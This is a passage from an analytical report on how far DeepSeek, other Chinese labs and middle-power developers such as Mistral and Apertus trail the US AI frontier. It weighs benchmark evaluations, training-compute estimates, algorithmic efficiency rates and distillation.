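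The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* objected that CAISI probably has a political agenda. CAISI claimed that the American lead was widening, whereas the Intelligence Index showed a fairly steady gap. The suspicion of a political agenda is reasonable, because NIST, which houses CAISI, described the centre in an earlier evaluation of DeepSeek as part of its efforts to "secure and advance American leadership in AI".

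CAISI's weighting also deserves scrutiny. Each field counts equally, so the three tests on which V4 Pro did worst carry half the total weight of the nine in CAISI's table. V4 Pro's results also vary across fields, so they poorly fit a formula that assumes a single ability. CAISI had not yet published a full description of PortBench or its method, so outsiders could not repeat the whole evaluation.

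However, CAISI says it committed to its tests before seeing the results, and it reproduced DeepSeek's own GPQA score to check that it was running the model properly. The heavy weight on three hard tests is also defensible, because when every model scores above 90%, as in mathematics, a better model can score only slightly higher than the rest.

Researchers outside the US government found a similar pattern. Håvard Tveit Ihle of the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment put Chinese models four to six months behind on public tests but eight to ten months behind on private ones, according to Hindustan Times' *China is having another AI moment*. He thought Chinese laboratories appeared to "teach to the test", possibly without meaning to. Britain's AI Security Institute ran 70 tests of narrow cyber skills and placed V4 Pro between GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, according to Clark (2026), in *Import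 AI 465*. That puts V4 Pro five to eight months behind on these skills.

Companies outside China also prepare for published tests. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* describes it as standard practice for many laboratories to buy training data for the tests on which they trail. If everyone does this, public scores overstate the abilities of American models too, but Tveit Ihle's comparison suggests that they overstate those of Chinese models more.

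DeepSeek's estimate is fair for familiar kinds of exam questions, but CAISI's is more accurate for unfamiliar tasks and long software projects. Tests like CAISI's matter more for judging whether DeepSeek had reached the frontier, because users want a frontier model mainly for work that no practice set covers.

### China's lag in the rest of 2026

DeepSeek made V4 generally available in August 2026 and later released V4.1, but other Chinese companies had overtaken it by then. *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost* reported that in June V4 Pro scored 44 on the Intelligence Index, against 51 for Zhipu's GLM-5.2 and 56 for Claude Opus 4.8. Recent estimates of China's lag therefore mostly describe Zhipu and Moonshot, the Beijing company that makes the Kimi models, and DeepSeek's own lag is probably longer.

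Epoch AI's figures for the average lag cover different groups of models and different periods. From 2023 to the end of 2025, Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months, ranging from four to fourteen. In October 2025, Epoch AI put the average lag for open-weight models from any country at three months. In May 2026 it raised this to four months for the period since January.

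That four-month lag corresponded to a gap of 8 ECI points, which Epoch AI compares to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. OpenAI took more than eight months to go from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5. An open-weight developer that is four months behind by date matching could therefore need more than eight months to reach the current frontier, if it advances only as fast as OpenAI did.

Most later estimates lie between four and seven months. In September 2026, Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reported on a study by Mozilla. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found that GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on Epoch AI's index of cyber skills, trailed the frontier by six to seven months. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* puts the best Chinese models six and a half months behind across dozens of tests.

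There is also some evidence that the gap had narrowed, at least in cyber skills. The British institute found leading open-weight models four to seven months behind in 2026, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. The gap it measured was somewhat longer on long, multi-stage attacks.

The longest lag cited in the autumn was a forecast by Ahmed (2026), who warned on 27 November in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models could trail by up to nine months if American companies stopped distillation. He gave Intelligence Index scores of 65 for Claude Fable 5.2 and 47 for Kimi K3.1 Pro. In August, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, the older Kimi K3 had scored 60, only three points below Claude Opus 5. Artificial Analysis changed its method between the two dates, so the two sets of scores are not comparable and do not show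 that the gap grew from 3 points to 18.

Some evidence supported the forecast. Since 19 November, a US rule has required licences for supplying Chinese companies with large amounts of advanced computing from data centres abroad. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) cited people close to the companies who said that Zhipu's GLM-5.5 was already late, partly because of safeguards against distillation, and that Moonshot might release major models once a year instead of every six months. Anthropic had linked nearly 200 million exchanges with its Claude models to suspected distillation by Chinese developers, including Alibaba, Moonshot and Zhipu. Moonshot denied that distillation explained Kimi K3's performance. If the accusations are right, Chinese companies have kept their lag short partly by learning from American models.

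### How chips and money held DeepSeek back

The six-operations formula used for V3 also works for V4 Pro, which DeepSeek trained on 33 trillion tokens:

6 × 49 billion × 33 trillion ≈ 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

That is about three times V3's training compute. At V3's speed per chip, the run would take about 8 million H800-hours and cost about $16 million at the hourly rent of $2 per chip that DeepSeek assumed for V3. That is still a modest sum, but the run would have taken more than five months on V3's cluster of 2,048 chips. The estimate excludes post-training and the extra compute needed to relate tokens to one another in very long documents.

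The leading American companies probably used far more compute. Epoch AI estimates 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-5 and 5 × 10²⁶ for xAI's Grok 4, about seven and fifty times V4 Pro's total, though it labels both estimates speculative. If CAISI is right that V4 Pro equals GPT-5, DeepSeek matched an eight-month-old model with perhaps a seventh of the compute. Capability does not depend on compute alone, since Grok 4 scored slightly below GPT-5 on the ECI. DeepSeek also trained a smaller model, V4 Flash, with 13 billion active parameters and 32 trillion tokens. By the same formula, V4 Flash took a quarter less compute than V3, yet its base model beat V3.2's on most of DeepSeek's tests.

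ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek V4* (2026) relays reporting by the Chinese outlet 36Kr that DeepSeek suffered a "relatively serious" training failure in mid-2025, while it was adapting its systems from Nvidia's chips to Huawei's. Insiders also described disagreements over the direction of training. ChinaTalk thinks the failure probably delayed V4 by months and that DeepSeek trained the final model on Nvidia chips after all. According to 36Kr, DeepSeek also postponed training a model that could handle more than text, mainly because it lacked computing power and cash.

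Running models also strained DeepSeek's chip supply. In mid-2025 Mint's *China has top-flight AI models. But it is struggling to run them* cited a report that DeepSeek had delayed its next model because it lacked the chips to serve users properly. This explanation and 36Kr's depend on unnamed sources. However, when DeepSeek launched V4 Pro, it publicly blamed "constraints on high-end compute" for limited service. It expected to cut the price considerably once Huawei shipped its new Ascend 950 systems in volume.

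DeepSeek gave up its independence from investors at about the same time. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, had said in 2024 that he was not interested in developing products. According to 36Kr's sources, DeepSeek opened itself to outside investors in April 2026 because it needed money to train larger models and to recruit and keep good researchers. Several core staff had left for companies such as Tencent, ByteDance and Xiaomi. Liang had earlier turned down a large company that wanted a 20% stake.

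A shortage of chips cannot fully explain why DeepSeek fell behind, because Zhipu and Moonshot overtook it under the same American export controls. ChinaTalk says DeepSeek was held back partly by Liang's neglect of revenue and by pressure to prove that Chinese chips could replace Nvidia's, while other laboratories relied on smuggled chips or rented Nvidia computing power abroad. In VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), Paul Triolo of the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group also described Moonshot and Alibaba as more dependent on foreign data centres than DeepSeek. The new American rule may therefore hurt DeepSeek less than Moonshot. But Triolo added that China's chip industry, on which DeepSeek has been preparing to depend, still struggles to supply enough capacity for training.

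DeepSeek roughly reached the frontier in January 2025, if "reached" allows for a lag of about three months, but V3.2 and V4 Pro did not reach it. Its lag has varied over time. DeepSeek was supposed to show how little computing power frontier AI requires, but it needed three times V3's compute to build a model that was still five to eight months behind on the harder tests, and it now says it does not have enough computing power.

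## Whether efficiency gains put the current frontier within a modest budget

Efficiency gains have repeatedly let developers on a modest budget match the frontier of a year or two earlier. They help much less with matching the current frontier, because the leading companies use the same gains and also add compute every year. How far a developer on a modest budget falls behind depends on how quickly efficiency improves, and published estimates range from about threefold to sixtyfold a year.

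### Wider access and a higher frontier

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) distinguishes two effects of rising efficiency. The access effect is that a given level of performance costs less over time, so more developers can afford it. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled pictures, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The performance effect is that a given sum of money buys more performance over time, which benefits the largest spender too.

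Both effects come from the same relationship:

performance = f(h(i))

Here i is the money invested in compute, h converts money into operations, and f converts operations into performance. Better chips improve h and better algorithms improve f. Either improvement raises the performance that any given budget can buy, whether small or large.

Pilz and colleagues illustrate this with a leading company, a second-tier firm and an individual, each with a constant budget. The leader reaches a new capability first, the second-tier firm later and the individual later still, by which time the leader can do much more. In reality, the leaders' budgets have grown. OpenAI spent at least $4.6 million on compute for GPT-3 in 2020 and reportedly up to $100 million on GPT-4 three years later. It also became more secretive, publishing the design and data of GPT-2 in 2019 but almost nothing of the kind for GPT-4.

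The gap can close where performance has a ceiling. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, and the leaders have had little left to gain since. Competition mathematics may be approaching a ceiling too, but CAISI's tests of software engineering and abstract puzzles showed no sign of one. Pilz and colleagues drew their curves to illustrate the argument and did not fit them to data, so the curves don't show how long a follower has to wait.

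### From a shortage of compute to a lag

Suppose the leader's training compute grows g-fold each year and algorithmic efficiency grows e-fold (e is just a growth factor here, not the mathematical constant). A follower has the same methods but only 1/k of the leader's compute. Its effective compute is then what the leader had L years earlier, where

(g × e)^L = k, and therefore L = ln k / (ln g + ln e).

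With g = 5, e = 3 and a tenth of the leader's compute (k = 10), the lag is 2.30 / 2.71 = 0.85 years, or about 10 months. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) cites slightly slower growth for notable models, 4.1-fold, which would make the lag 11 months.

This follower stays 10 months behind only if its own compute also grows fivefold a year. If its compute stays fixed, k grows fivefold instead, and the lag increases each year by

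ln g / (ln g + ln e) = 1.61 / 2.71 = 0.59 years,

which is about 7 months. Its models still improve, because its effective compute triples every year. But in twelve months it covers only the ground that the leader covers in five.

With e = 60, the follower with a tenth of the compute is about 5 months behind, and the one with fixed compute falls a further 3 to 4 months behind each year. Faster progress shortens the first follower's lag because the leader makes a tenfold gain in less time. It does not narrow the gap in capability, since that follower still has only a tenth of the leader's effective compute.

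The formula assumes that new methods reach everyone immediately and free of charge. If they don't, k has to include the difference in efficiency. A follower with a tenth of the leader's compute and methods half as efficient has a k of 20 and is 13 months behind at e = 3. If its methods are twice as efficient as the leader's, k is 5 and it is 7 months behind. The formula also assumes that effective compute alone determines capability, so it doesn't account for good judgement, bad luck or a failed training run like the one that reportedly delayed V4.

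Keeping k constant soon becomes expensive. If a state started with a run like V3's, at $5.6 million, and increased its compute fivefold every year, it would need 125 times as much compute three years later. At constant prices, that run would cost about $700 million. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) cites an increase in compute per dollar of about 1.3-fold a year, which would lower the cost to roughly $320 million. These estimates exclude the research behind the final run.

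### How fast efficiency improves

The best-known estimate of e is 3. It comes from a 2024 study led by Anson Ho of Epoch AI, which covered the pre-training of language models from 2012 to 2023. Ho's later work gives higher figures. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, first combined the results of many tests into one capability score and then related that score to compute:

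capability = s × ln(compute) + b

The slope s is the gain from more compute with the same methods, and b rises as methods improve. The estimate of s comes from three generations of Meta's Llama models, because Meta trained the different sizes within each generation in the same way. The average slope was 0.168, and b rose by 0.297 a year among the leading models. Dividing 0.297 by 0.168 and undoing the logarithm gives about a sixfold yearly fall in the compute needed for a given capability.

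That result depends heavily on the slope. The Llama 2 models alone imply a rate of 4, and the Llama 3.1 models alone imply 20. Ho and colleagues give an overall range of 1 to 50. They left out distilled models because a distilled model's compute figure excludes the compute used to train its teacher.

The highest estimates are in Aaron Scher's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Scher took a series of scores on the Intelligence Index and measured how fast the least compute used to reach each one fell between 2023 and 2025. The median rate was 16-fold a year, while an average weighted by his own judgement was 57-fold, which he rounded to 60. The rates for individual scores ranged from about 2-fold to nearly 30,000-fold, which is absurd for a real trend and shows how few models some of the rates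 are based on.

Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind, who also worked on the Rosetta Stone paper, took this spread as a sign that the method was unreliable. He first blamed two models known for using a lot of compute, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3. When Scher removed them, the median stayed at 16 and the average fell only to 44, and Shah withdrew that objection. His other objections seem sound. Newer models are more likely to have trained for the tests, and reasoning models move some of the compute from training to use. But Shah agreed that 3 was too low for catching up, and Scher himself expected about 20, with a range of 2 to 200.

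The estimates differ partly because they measure different things. Scher measured how quickly the cost of repeating an achievement falls once somebody has managed it. Followers benefit from distillation and from knowing that it can be done, and his figures include post-training, which the estimate of 3 leaves out. This is the right kind of rate for a follower, whose lag depends on how fast the leader's old results get cheaper, but it is also the least certain.

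In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Ho reviewed all these estimates, including his own, and settled on a best guess of 10, with a range of 2 to 50. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could restrain advanced AI, still cited a range of 3 to 60 in August. With g = 5, the estimates give these lags:

| e | Basis | Lag with a tenth of the compute | Lag with a hundredth | Added each year if compute is fixed |
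|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Ho's 2024 study | 10 months | 20 months | 7 months |
| 6 | Ho and colleagues | 8 months | 16 months | 6 months |
| 10 | Epoch AI, best guess | 7 months | 14 months | 5 months |
| 16 | MIRI, median | 6 months | 13 months | 4 months |
| 60 | MIRI, weighted average | 5 months | 10 months | 3 months |

V4 Pro allows a rough check, because CAISI put it eight months behind the frontier and Epoch AI speculatively estimates that the leaders used between seven and fifty times its training compute. If they used seven times as much, a rate of 3 implies a lag of nearly nine months. If they used fifty times as much, the same rate implies 17 months, and matching the eight-month lag would take a rate of around 60. DeepSeek's record therefore fits either a small shortage of compute with slow progress or a large shortage with fast progress, and outsiders can't tell which without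 reliable figures for the American models.

### Better data and gains that depend on scale

Ho doubted that better algorithms alone could explain such high rates. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so if efficiency had improved tenfold a year, V3 would have been about a million times more efficient than GPT-2, although the two designs are not that different. He thinks much of the gain came from data. Developers used to train on raw web pages, but now they filter their text heavily and generate some of it with other models, which costs money. Surge AI, which sells training data, had over $1 billion in revenue, and according to Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions on data. Developers trying to catch up would still have to buy or build this data, even if they could read about the new algorithms.

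Another possibility is that some algorithms save more compute in larger training runs. Gundlach and colleagues tested this on small models by removing modern techniques or replacing them with older ones. Most of the techniques saved less than half the compute, and together they made training 7.9 times more efficient. The main exception was the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, which processes all the tokens of a passage at once. The transformer was about 8 times more efficient than the older LSTM, which reads tokens in sequence, at a low level of performance and 29 times more efficient at a higher one.

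Gundlach and colleagues extended this trend to the larger training runs of 2023 and could account for a total gain of about 3,360-fold since LSTMs. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of that gain came from the transformer and from a later correction in how developers divide compute between model size and training text. Both help more as runs get bigger. For small runs, the researchers put the total gain over a decade at perhaps 20-fold, less than the gain from better chips. They conclude that algorithmic progress has favoured developers with a lot of compute.

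If that is right, some of the yearly progress that other studies measure comes from the leaders' growth in compute. In the extreme case, all progress would come from scale, and e would be 1. A developer with a tenth of the compute would then trail by 17 months, and one with fixed compute would stop improving. That is clearly too pessimistic, because small models such as DeepSeek's V4 Flash have kept getting better. Gundlach and colleagues also experimented on models with fewer than 30 million parameters and extrapolated across several orders of magnitude. A middle power that trained models the size of V3 would be far above the scales at which the transformer's advantage is small.

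Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, drew a more hopeful lesson for developers with few chips. In their experiments, also on small models, combining techniques that work at any scale improved efficiency by up to 3.5 times. They argue that restrictions on hardware therefore cannot stop all progress. However, they class mixture-of-experts designs, the source of V3's largest saving, among the techniques that need a lot of compute to work well. Techniques that work at any scale also help the leader, so they do not change k.

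### What 809 models show

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, tried to separate the contributions of compute and efficiency statistically. They collected 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025, with their training compute and their scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. Their regression was

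ln(y / (1 − y)) = β₀ + β × log₁₀(c) + period effect + developer effect + remainder

where y is the score, corrected for guessing, and c is the training compute. The left side is the log-odds of a right answer. The period effect measures progress that all developers share, the developer effect measures what one company does better than others (the "secret sauce"), and the remainder belongs to the individual model. They estimated β at 0.79, which means that ten times the compute would raise a score of 50% to about 69%.

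Dividing any of the other effects by β gives the equivalent increase in compute, in powers of ten. Shared progress between the first and last periods raised the log-odds by 0.69, which is equivalent to a 7.5-fold gain in efficiency. The midpoints of the two periods are about 19 months apart, so the gain was roughly 3.5-fold a year, close to the older estimate of threefold.

Over the same time, compute at the frontier grew about 5,000-fold, and Mertens and colleagues attribute 80–90% of frontier performance to compute. The top score rose from 30% in the first period, for Meta's Llama 2 70B, to 85% in the last, for OpenAI's GPT-4.5. This was an increase of 2.5 in log-odds. The added compute alone would have produced an increase of 2.9. Shared progress added 0.7 and OpenAI's advantage over Meta added 0.3, but GPT-4.5 scored lower than expected for an OpenAI model with that much compute, which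 subtracted 1.3.

The figure of 5,000 relies on an outside estimate of 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP for GPT-4.5, which is eight times Epoch AI's estimate for the later Grok 4 and probably too high. But the conclusion would hold even if the estimate were ten times too high, since scaling would still have contributed 2.1 of the 2.5 at the same β.

Their check without such estimates is less convincing. It leaves DeepSeek-V3 as the best model of the last period, but they list its training compute as 10²⁵·⁸ FLOP, nearly twenty times the figure implied by its active parameters, apparently because they also counted the inactive ones. With the lower figure, V3 used about four times the compute of Llama 2 70B. At their own β, that explains about 0.5 of the 1.8 increase in log-odds, and efficiency has to explain the rest. V3 is therefore better evidence for large efficiency gains than their tables suggest, even though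 it scored 11 points below GPT-4.5.

The same problem affects their estimate for DeepSeek as a company. They found that DeepSeek got 2.3 times as much out of its compute as small developers did, a difference that was not statistically significant, while Microsoft got about 60 times as much. The DeepSeek figure is probably too low. Microsoft's may partly reflect its Phi models, which Epoch AI mentions as an example of how far training on generated text can reduce compute.

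In the data, efficiency mattered a great deal below the frontier. The access effect shows in the compute needed to reach a score of 15%, which fell 50-fold among the major developers and nearly 8,000-fold when small developers were included. Efficiency also varied widely among models from the same company. After adjusting for compute and date, models at the 90th percentile were 41 times as efficient as those at the 10th. With that much variation, a follower could catch up once with an unusually efficient model and then fail to repeat it.

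The study has limits. It depends mainly on one test, although a second analysis using mathematics problems gave similar results, with compute accounting for about three quarters of frontier performance. It ends in March 2025 and leaves out reasoning models, including OpenAI's o1, because the data did not record how much compute they used for reasoning. When Mertens and colleagues added ten of these models, frontier performance depended less on compute, though compute was still the largest factor. The findings therefore apply best to the earlier way of improving models, which reasoning models were already starting to replace when DeepSeek released R1.

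### Distillation and GPT-5

Distillation is the quickest way for a follower to save compute. In an early example that Epoch AI cites, DistilBERT kept 97% of the capabilities of BERT, an older language model, for 3% of its training compute. The saving looks so large because the usual accounting leaves out the compute used to train the original model. If the strongest existing model took 10²⁵ FLOP to train, distillation can reproduce its abilities with much less, but it does not show how to build a better model with 10²⁵ FLOP.

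Distillation shortens a follower's lag but doesn't remove it, because the follower still has to wait for the leader to give outsiders access to a model, then collect the model's answers and train on them. Distillation also makes the lag depend on the leader, who can delay access or try to block large-scale copying, as American companies did in 2026. Epoch AI thinks ordinary efficiency gains explain much of how DeepSeek got close to o1 within months, especially if it used a lot of distillation.

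GPT-5 is harder to reconcile with the view that capability depends mainly on compute. OpenAI released it several months after GPT-4.5 and seems to have used less training compute, 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP by Epoch AI's estimate. For GPT-4.5, one commenter on Scher's post gave about 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and Mertens and colleagues give a figure twenty times higher. Yet GPT-5 scored 2.65 on the capability scale of Ho and colleagues, against 2.09 for GPT-4.5, a difference equal to about a year of progress at the frontier. Reasoning probably accounts for much of this difference. By one Epoch AI estimate, early reasoning training improved models about as much as a tenfold increase in pre-training compute, but made them more expensive to run.

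At V3's cost per operation, a training run of GPT-5's size would cost about $110 million, which many middle powers could afford. This is the best argument that a frontier model was within a modest budget in 2025. But OpenAI had already built GPT-4.5 and several reasoning models before it trained GPT-5. The same commenter recalled a forecast by Daniel Kokotajlo, who writes scenarios of AI development, that OpenAI would need GPT-4.5 to make GPT-5. If it did, the cost of the final run excludes the cost of a much larger earlier run.

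The leaders' compute may also not keep growing fivefold a year. Epoch AI observed in 2026 that capabilities had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, and thought better data was the more likely reason. If growth stopped entirely, a follower with a tenth of the compute would be 25 months behind at e = 3. The lag would be that long because the frontier would move more slowly, but it would no longer increase, and every chip the follower added would shorten it. A middle power's chances of catching up therefore depend more on a pause in the leaders' spending than on faster algorithms.

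### The compute that research takes

A follower could also try to find better methods itself. To estimate how much compute this takes, Barnett listed 36 pre-training innovations used in Llama 3 or DeepSeek V3 and added up the compute used for experiments in the papers that introduced them. About half could have been developed with no more than eight H100 chips, or with less total compute than OpenAI used to train GPT-2 in 2019. A quarter needed hardly any compute, because they were faster ways of doing the same calculation. The inventors of the transformer used one machine with eight chips and about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, less than a fifty-thousandth of the compute used in V3's final training run.

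By this measure, research is within reach of a good university. However, Barnett counted only published experiments, which leaves out failures and often later full-scale tests. Among innovations that needed significant compute, the amount required also grew about 2.5-fold a year. If that continues, the typical one in 2028 will take about 1,000 H100s and 10²⁴ FLOP, nearly a third of V3's training compute. A middle power could afford several such projects, but V3 alone used 17 of the innovations on Barnett's list, only 5 of which came from DeepSeek.

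Henry Josephson, a co-author of Sanderson's, is more pessimistic. He wrote in Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* that the largest advances had needed large amounts of compute to develop and validate. That seems to conflict with the transformer, which was first developed with little compute, but the two findings are compatible if confirming an idea takes much more compute than coming up with it. Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, has described many innovations that "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". Gundlach and colleagues point out that the reverse can happen too, so a laboratory with few chips may discard an idea that would have worked in a larger run.

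Even a discovery that improves efficiency brings a follower closer only while the leaders lack it. At g = 5 and e = 3, a secret method that doubled efficiency would shorten the lag by about three months. If the follower published the method, as DeepSeek did with its methods, the leaders could use it too, and the follower would lose that gain.

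## What models built in middle powers have achieved

DeepSeek's descriptions of how it built V3 and R1 have been public since early 2025, and several developers in middle powers have used more training compute than V3 took. None had reached the frontier by November 2026. The French company Mistral AI came closest. Its Large 4, released in October 2026, scored about as well as DeepSeek's latest models but far below the best American ones. Most other national models are smaller, or their developers put languages, openness or lawful data ahead of high scores.

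### Who built what, and with how much compute

Private investors pay for most of France's effort. In December 2025 Mistral AI released Large 3, which it trained on 3,000 Nvidia H200 chips. The model has 675 billion parameters and uses 41 billion of them for each token. Mistral released a preview of Large 4 on 6 October 2026. Mistral AI's *Mistral Large 4* (2026) gives the model's size as 1.05 trillion parameters, with 52 billion active for each token. Mistral trained it on 3,800 of Nvidia's newer Grace Blackwell chips over roughly two months, according to Tom's Hardware's *Mistral’s new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests*.

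Mistral's launch figures for Large 4 left out the number of training tokens, so the six-operations formula cannot be used. The chips and the duration still allow an estimate. A Blackwell chip does about two and a half times as much 16-bit arithmetic per second as an H100. If Mistral kept its chips as busy as DeepSeek and Meta kept theirs, each one averaged about 825 trillion operations per second, and 60 days of training comes to

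3,800 × 825 trillion × 5.2 million seconds ≈ 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

That is five times the compute used for V3. The true figure could be half as much, because the two months may include reinforcement learning, during which chips usually do less useful arithmetic. The run would have cost about $27 million if each H100-equivalent hour cost $2, the price per chip-hour that DeepSeek assumed.

Switzerland's Apertus is a public project run jointly by two federal universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, and the national supercomputing centre (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, *Apertus*, 2025). The larger Apertus model, released in September 2025, has 70 billion parameters, uses all of them for every token and was trained on about 15 trillion tokens.

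In August 2025 South Korea's science ministry picked five teams, led by Naver, SK Telecom, LG AI Research, Upstage and NC AI, for a contest to build models with at least 95% of the performance of the leading foreign ones. It offered them chips and data, and planned to eliminate teams in stages. The teams' first models included LG's K-EXAONE, SK Telecom's A.X K1 and Upstage's Solar Open.

The United Arab Emirates backs two families of models, Falcon from the Technology Innovation Institute and K2 from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence. India's government gave the startup Sarvam access to 4,096 H100 chips under the IndiaAI Mission, part of a national strategy that Chatham House values at $1.25 billion.

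The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) describes two models from LLM-jp, a Japanese research collaboration led from the National Institute of Informatics. Each was trained on about 10.5 trillion tokens. Canada's federal government promised up to C$240 million for computing to Cohere, a private company that sells models to businesses. Cohere's Command A, from March 2025, has 111 billion parameters. The company did not publish a token count, so outsiders cannot calculate the training compute.

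| Model | Country | Released | Active parameters | Tokens | Training compute (FLOP) | Multiple of V3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3, for comparison | China | December 2024 | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 1 |
| Falcon-H1 34B | UAE | May 2025 | 34 billion | up to 18 trillion | up to 3.7 × 10²⁴ | 1.1 |
| Apertus 70B | Switzerland | September 2025 | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | 1.9 |
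| K2-V2 | UAE | December 2025 | 70 billion | 12 trillion | 5.0 × 10²⁴ | 1.5 |
| A.X K1 | South Korea | about January 2026 | 33 billion | 10 trillion | 2.0 × 10²⁴ | 0.6 |
| K-EXAONE | South Korea | about January 2026 | 23 billion | 11 trillion | 1.5 × 10²⁴ | 0.5 |
| Solar Open | South Korea | about January 2026 | 12 billion | 19.7 trillion | 1.4 × 10²⁴ | 0.4 |
| Sarvam 105B | India | February 2026 | 10 billion | 12 trillion | 7 × 10²³ | 0.2 |
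| LLM-jp-4 8B | Japan | 2026 | 8 billion | 10.5 trillion | 5 × 10²³ | 0.15 |
| LLM-jp-4 32B-A3B | Japan | 2026 | 3 billion | 10.5 trillion | 2 × 10²³ | 0.06 |
| Mistral Large 4 | France | October 2026 | 52 billion | not in launch figures | about 1.6 × 10²⁵ (estimate) | 5 |

A middle power had trained a model with slightly more compute than V3 more than a year before V3 was finished. In 2023 the Technology Innovation Institute in the United Arab Emirates trained Falcon 180B, which has 180 billion parameters, on 3.5 trillion tokens. At six FLOP per parameter per token, that took an estimated 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Falcon 180B was one of the best open-weight models of its day, but it was weaker than GPT-4 and far weaker than V3.

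The Korean, Indian and Japanese models used less compute than V3, in some cases much less. Ashwini Vaishnaw had promised Indian foundation models from at least six developers within eight to ten months. Sarvam's large model arrived after about thirteen months and used a fifth of V3's compute. Upstage's chief technology officer had thought matching DeepSeek would take 15,000 chips and two years. The company's first contest model used less than half of V3's compute, so it did not test his estimate.

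The two Japanese models also show how much compute a mixture of experts saves. Both trained on the same text in two phases, the first with 6.3 trillion tokens and the second with 4.2 trillion, which had more mathematics and code. The larger model has 32 billion parameters and the smaller has 8 billion, but the larger one activates only 8 of its 128 experts for each token, so training it took less than half as much compute.

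### Why Apertus fell short of V3 with twice the compute

If compute were all that mattered, Apertus should have beaten V3, which took about half as much:

Apertus: 6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion ≈ 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

Apertus performed about as well as Llama 3.1 70B, which Meta had released fourteen months earlier. The Apertus team compared the two base models on six tests of everyday reasoning and language understanding, where Apertus averaged 67.5% and Llama 67.3%. The models have the same number of parameters and were trained on about as much text, so the Swiss team got roughly the same performance as Meta from similar compute. However, everyday reasoning tests make Apertus look stronger than it is, because decent models all score similarly on them. It was weaker in mathematics and programming. The base version of DeepSeek's V3, by contrast, beat Llama 3.1 405B, which is much larger than the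 70B model, on most of DeepSeek's benchmarks.

Part of the explanation is that Apertus is dense, meaning it uses every parameter for every token, whereas V3 is a mixture of experts and uses only some of them. A dense model therefore lacks V3's largest saving in computation, but it is easier to train and fits on a single server, which suits universities and hospitals that want to run it themselves.

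The Swiss team also made choices that earn no credit on a test in English. They accepted restrictions on data that DeepSeek did not, removing text from websites whose owners had asked AI crawlers to stay away, even where the text had been collected before the request. About 40% of their data was in languages other than English, and the data covered more than a thousand languages. To stop the model from memorising long passages, they left some tokens out when calculating its prediction error during training.

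It is hard to say how much these rules hurt the model's performance. Members of the project found in experiments with small models that leaving out the websites that objected made almost no difference to general knowledge, but hurt more in fields such as medicine, where a few publishers own much of the best text. The share of non-English text in the training data probably lowered English scores more than the rules did, since every token of Romansh or Swahili takes the place of one in English.

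Apertus also lacked the kind of reinforcement learning that turned DeepSeek's V3 into R1. That stage took only about 5% as many chip-hours as training V3, so its Swiss developers could have found the chips. More likely, they lacked people with experience in it or did not want to make it a priority.

Like Apertus, the Emirati model K2-V2 is dense and has 70 billion parameters, but it used a fifth less compute. Its developers added a lot of worked reasoning to the later stages of training and reported that it beat Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B, which was ahead of Apertus on the Swiss team's tests. The choice of training text and the purpose for which developers chose it therefore made a large difference, and Apertus's size and compute were not its main limits.

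### How close Mistral Large 4 came

Large 4 is a better test of the claim about middle powers because Mistral presents itself as a frontier company. The scores below are from version 4.3.2 of the Intelligence Index. *Code, finance, français, cybersécurité... On a testé Mistral Large 4*, in Journal du Net, gives several of them to one decimal place, and Tom's Hardware gives the other scores and the costs.

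| Model | Developer | Score | Cost per test task |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 52.7 | not given |
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | Xiaomi | 46 | $0.13 |
| GLM-5.3 | Zhipu | 44.8 | $2.01 |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot | 43.6 | $2.00 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | Zhipu | 42 | $0.25 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | DeepSeek | 39.5 | $0.27 |
| Mistral Large 4 (preview) | Mistral | 38.4 | $1.13 |
| GPT-6 Luna | OpenAI | 38.1 | $0.07 |
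| DeepSeek V4 Pro (August version) | DeepSeek | 36 | $0.67 |

Mistral had caught up with DeepSeek. Its Large 4 model scored two points more than the August version of V4 Pro and one point less than V4.1 Flash. This supports the idea that a middle power can match DeepSeek, and a private French company did so with fewer than 4,000 chips. By 2026, though, DeepSeek was no longer the best developer even in China. Xiaomi's model, about the same size as Large 4, scored eight points more at roughly a ninth of the cost. Zhipu's GLM-5.3-Flash also scored higher, with about a third of the parameters.

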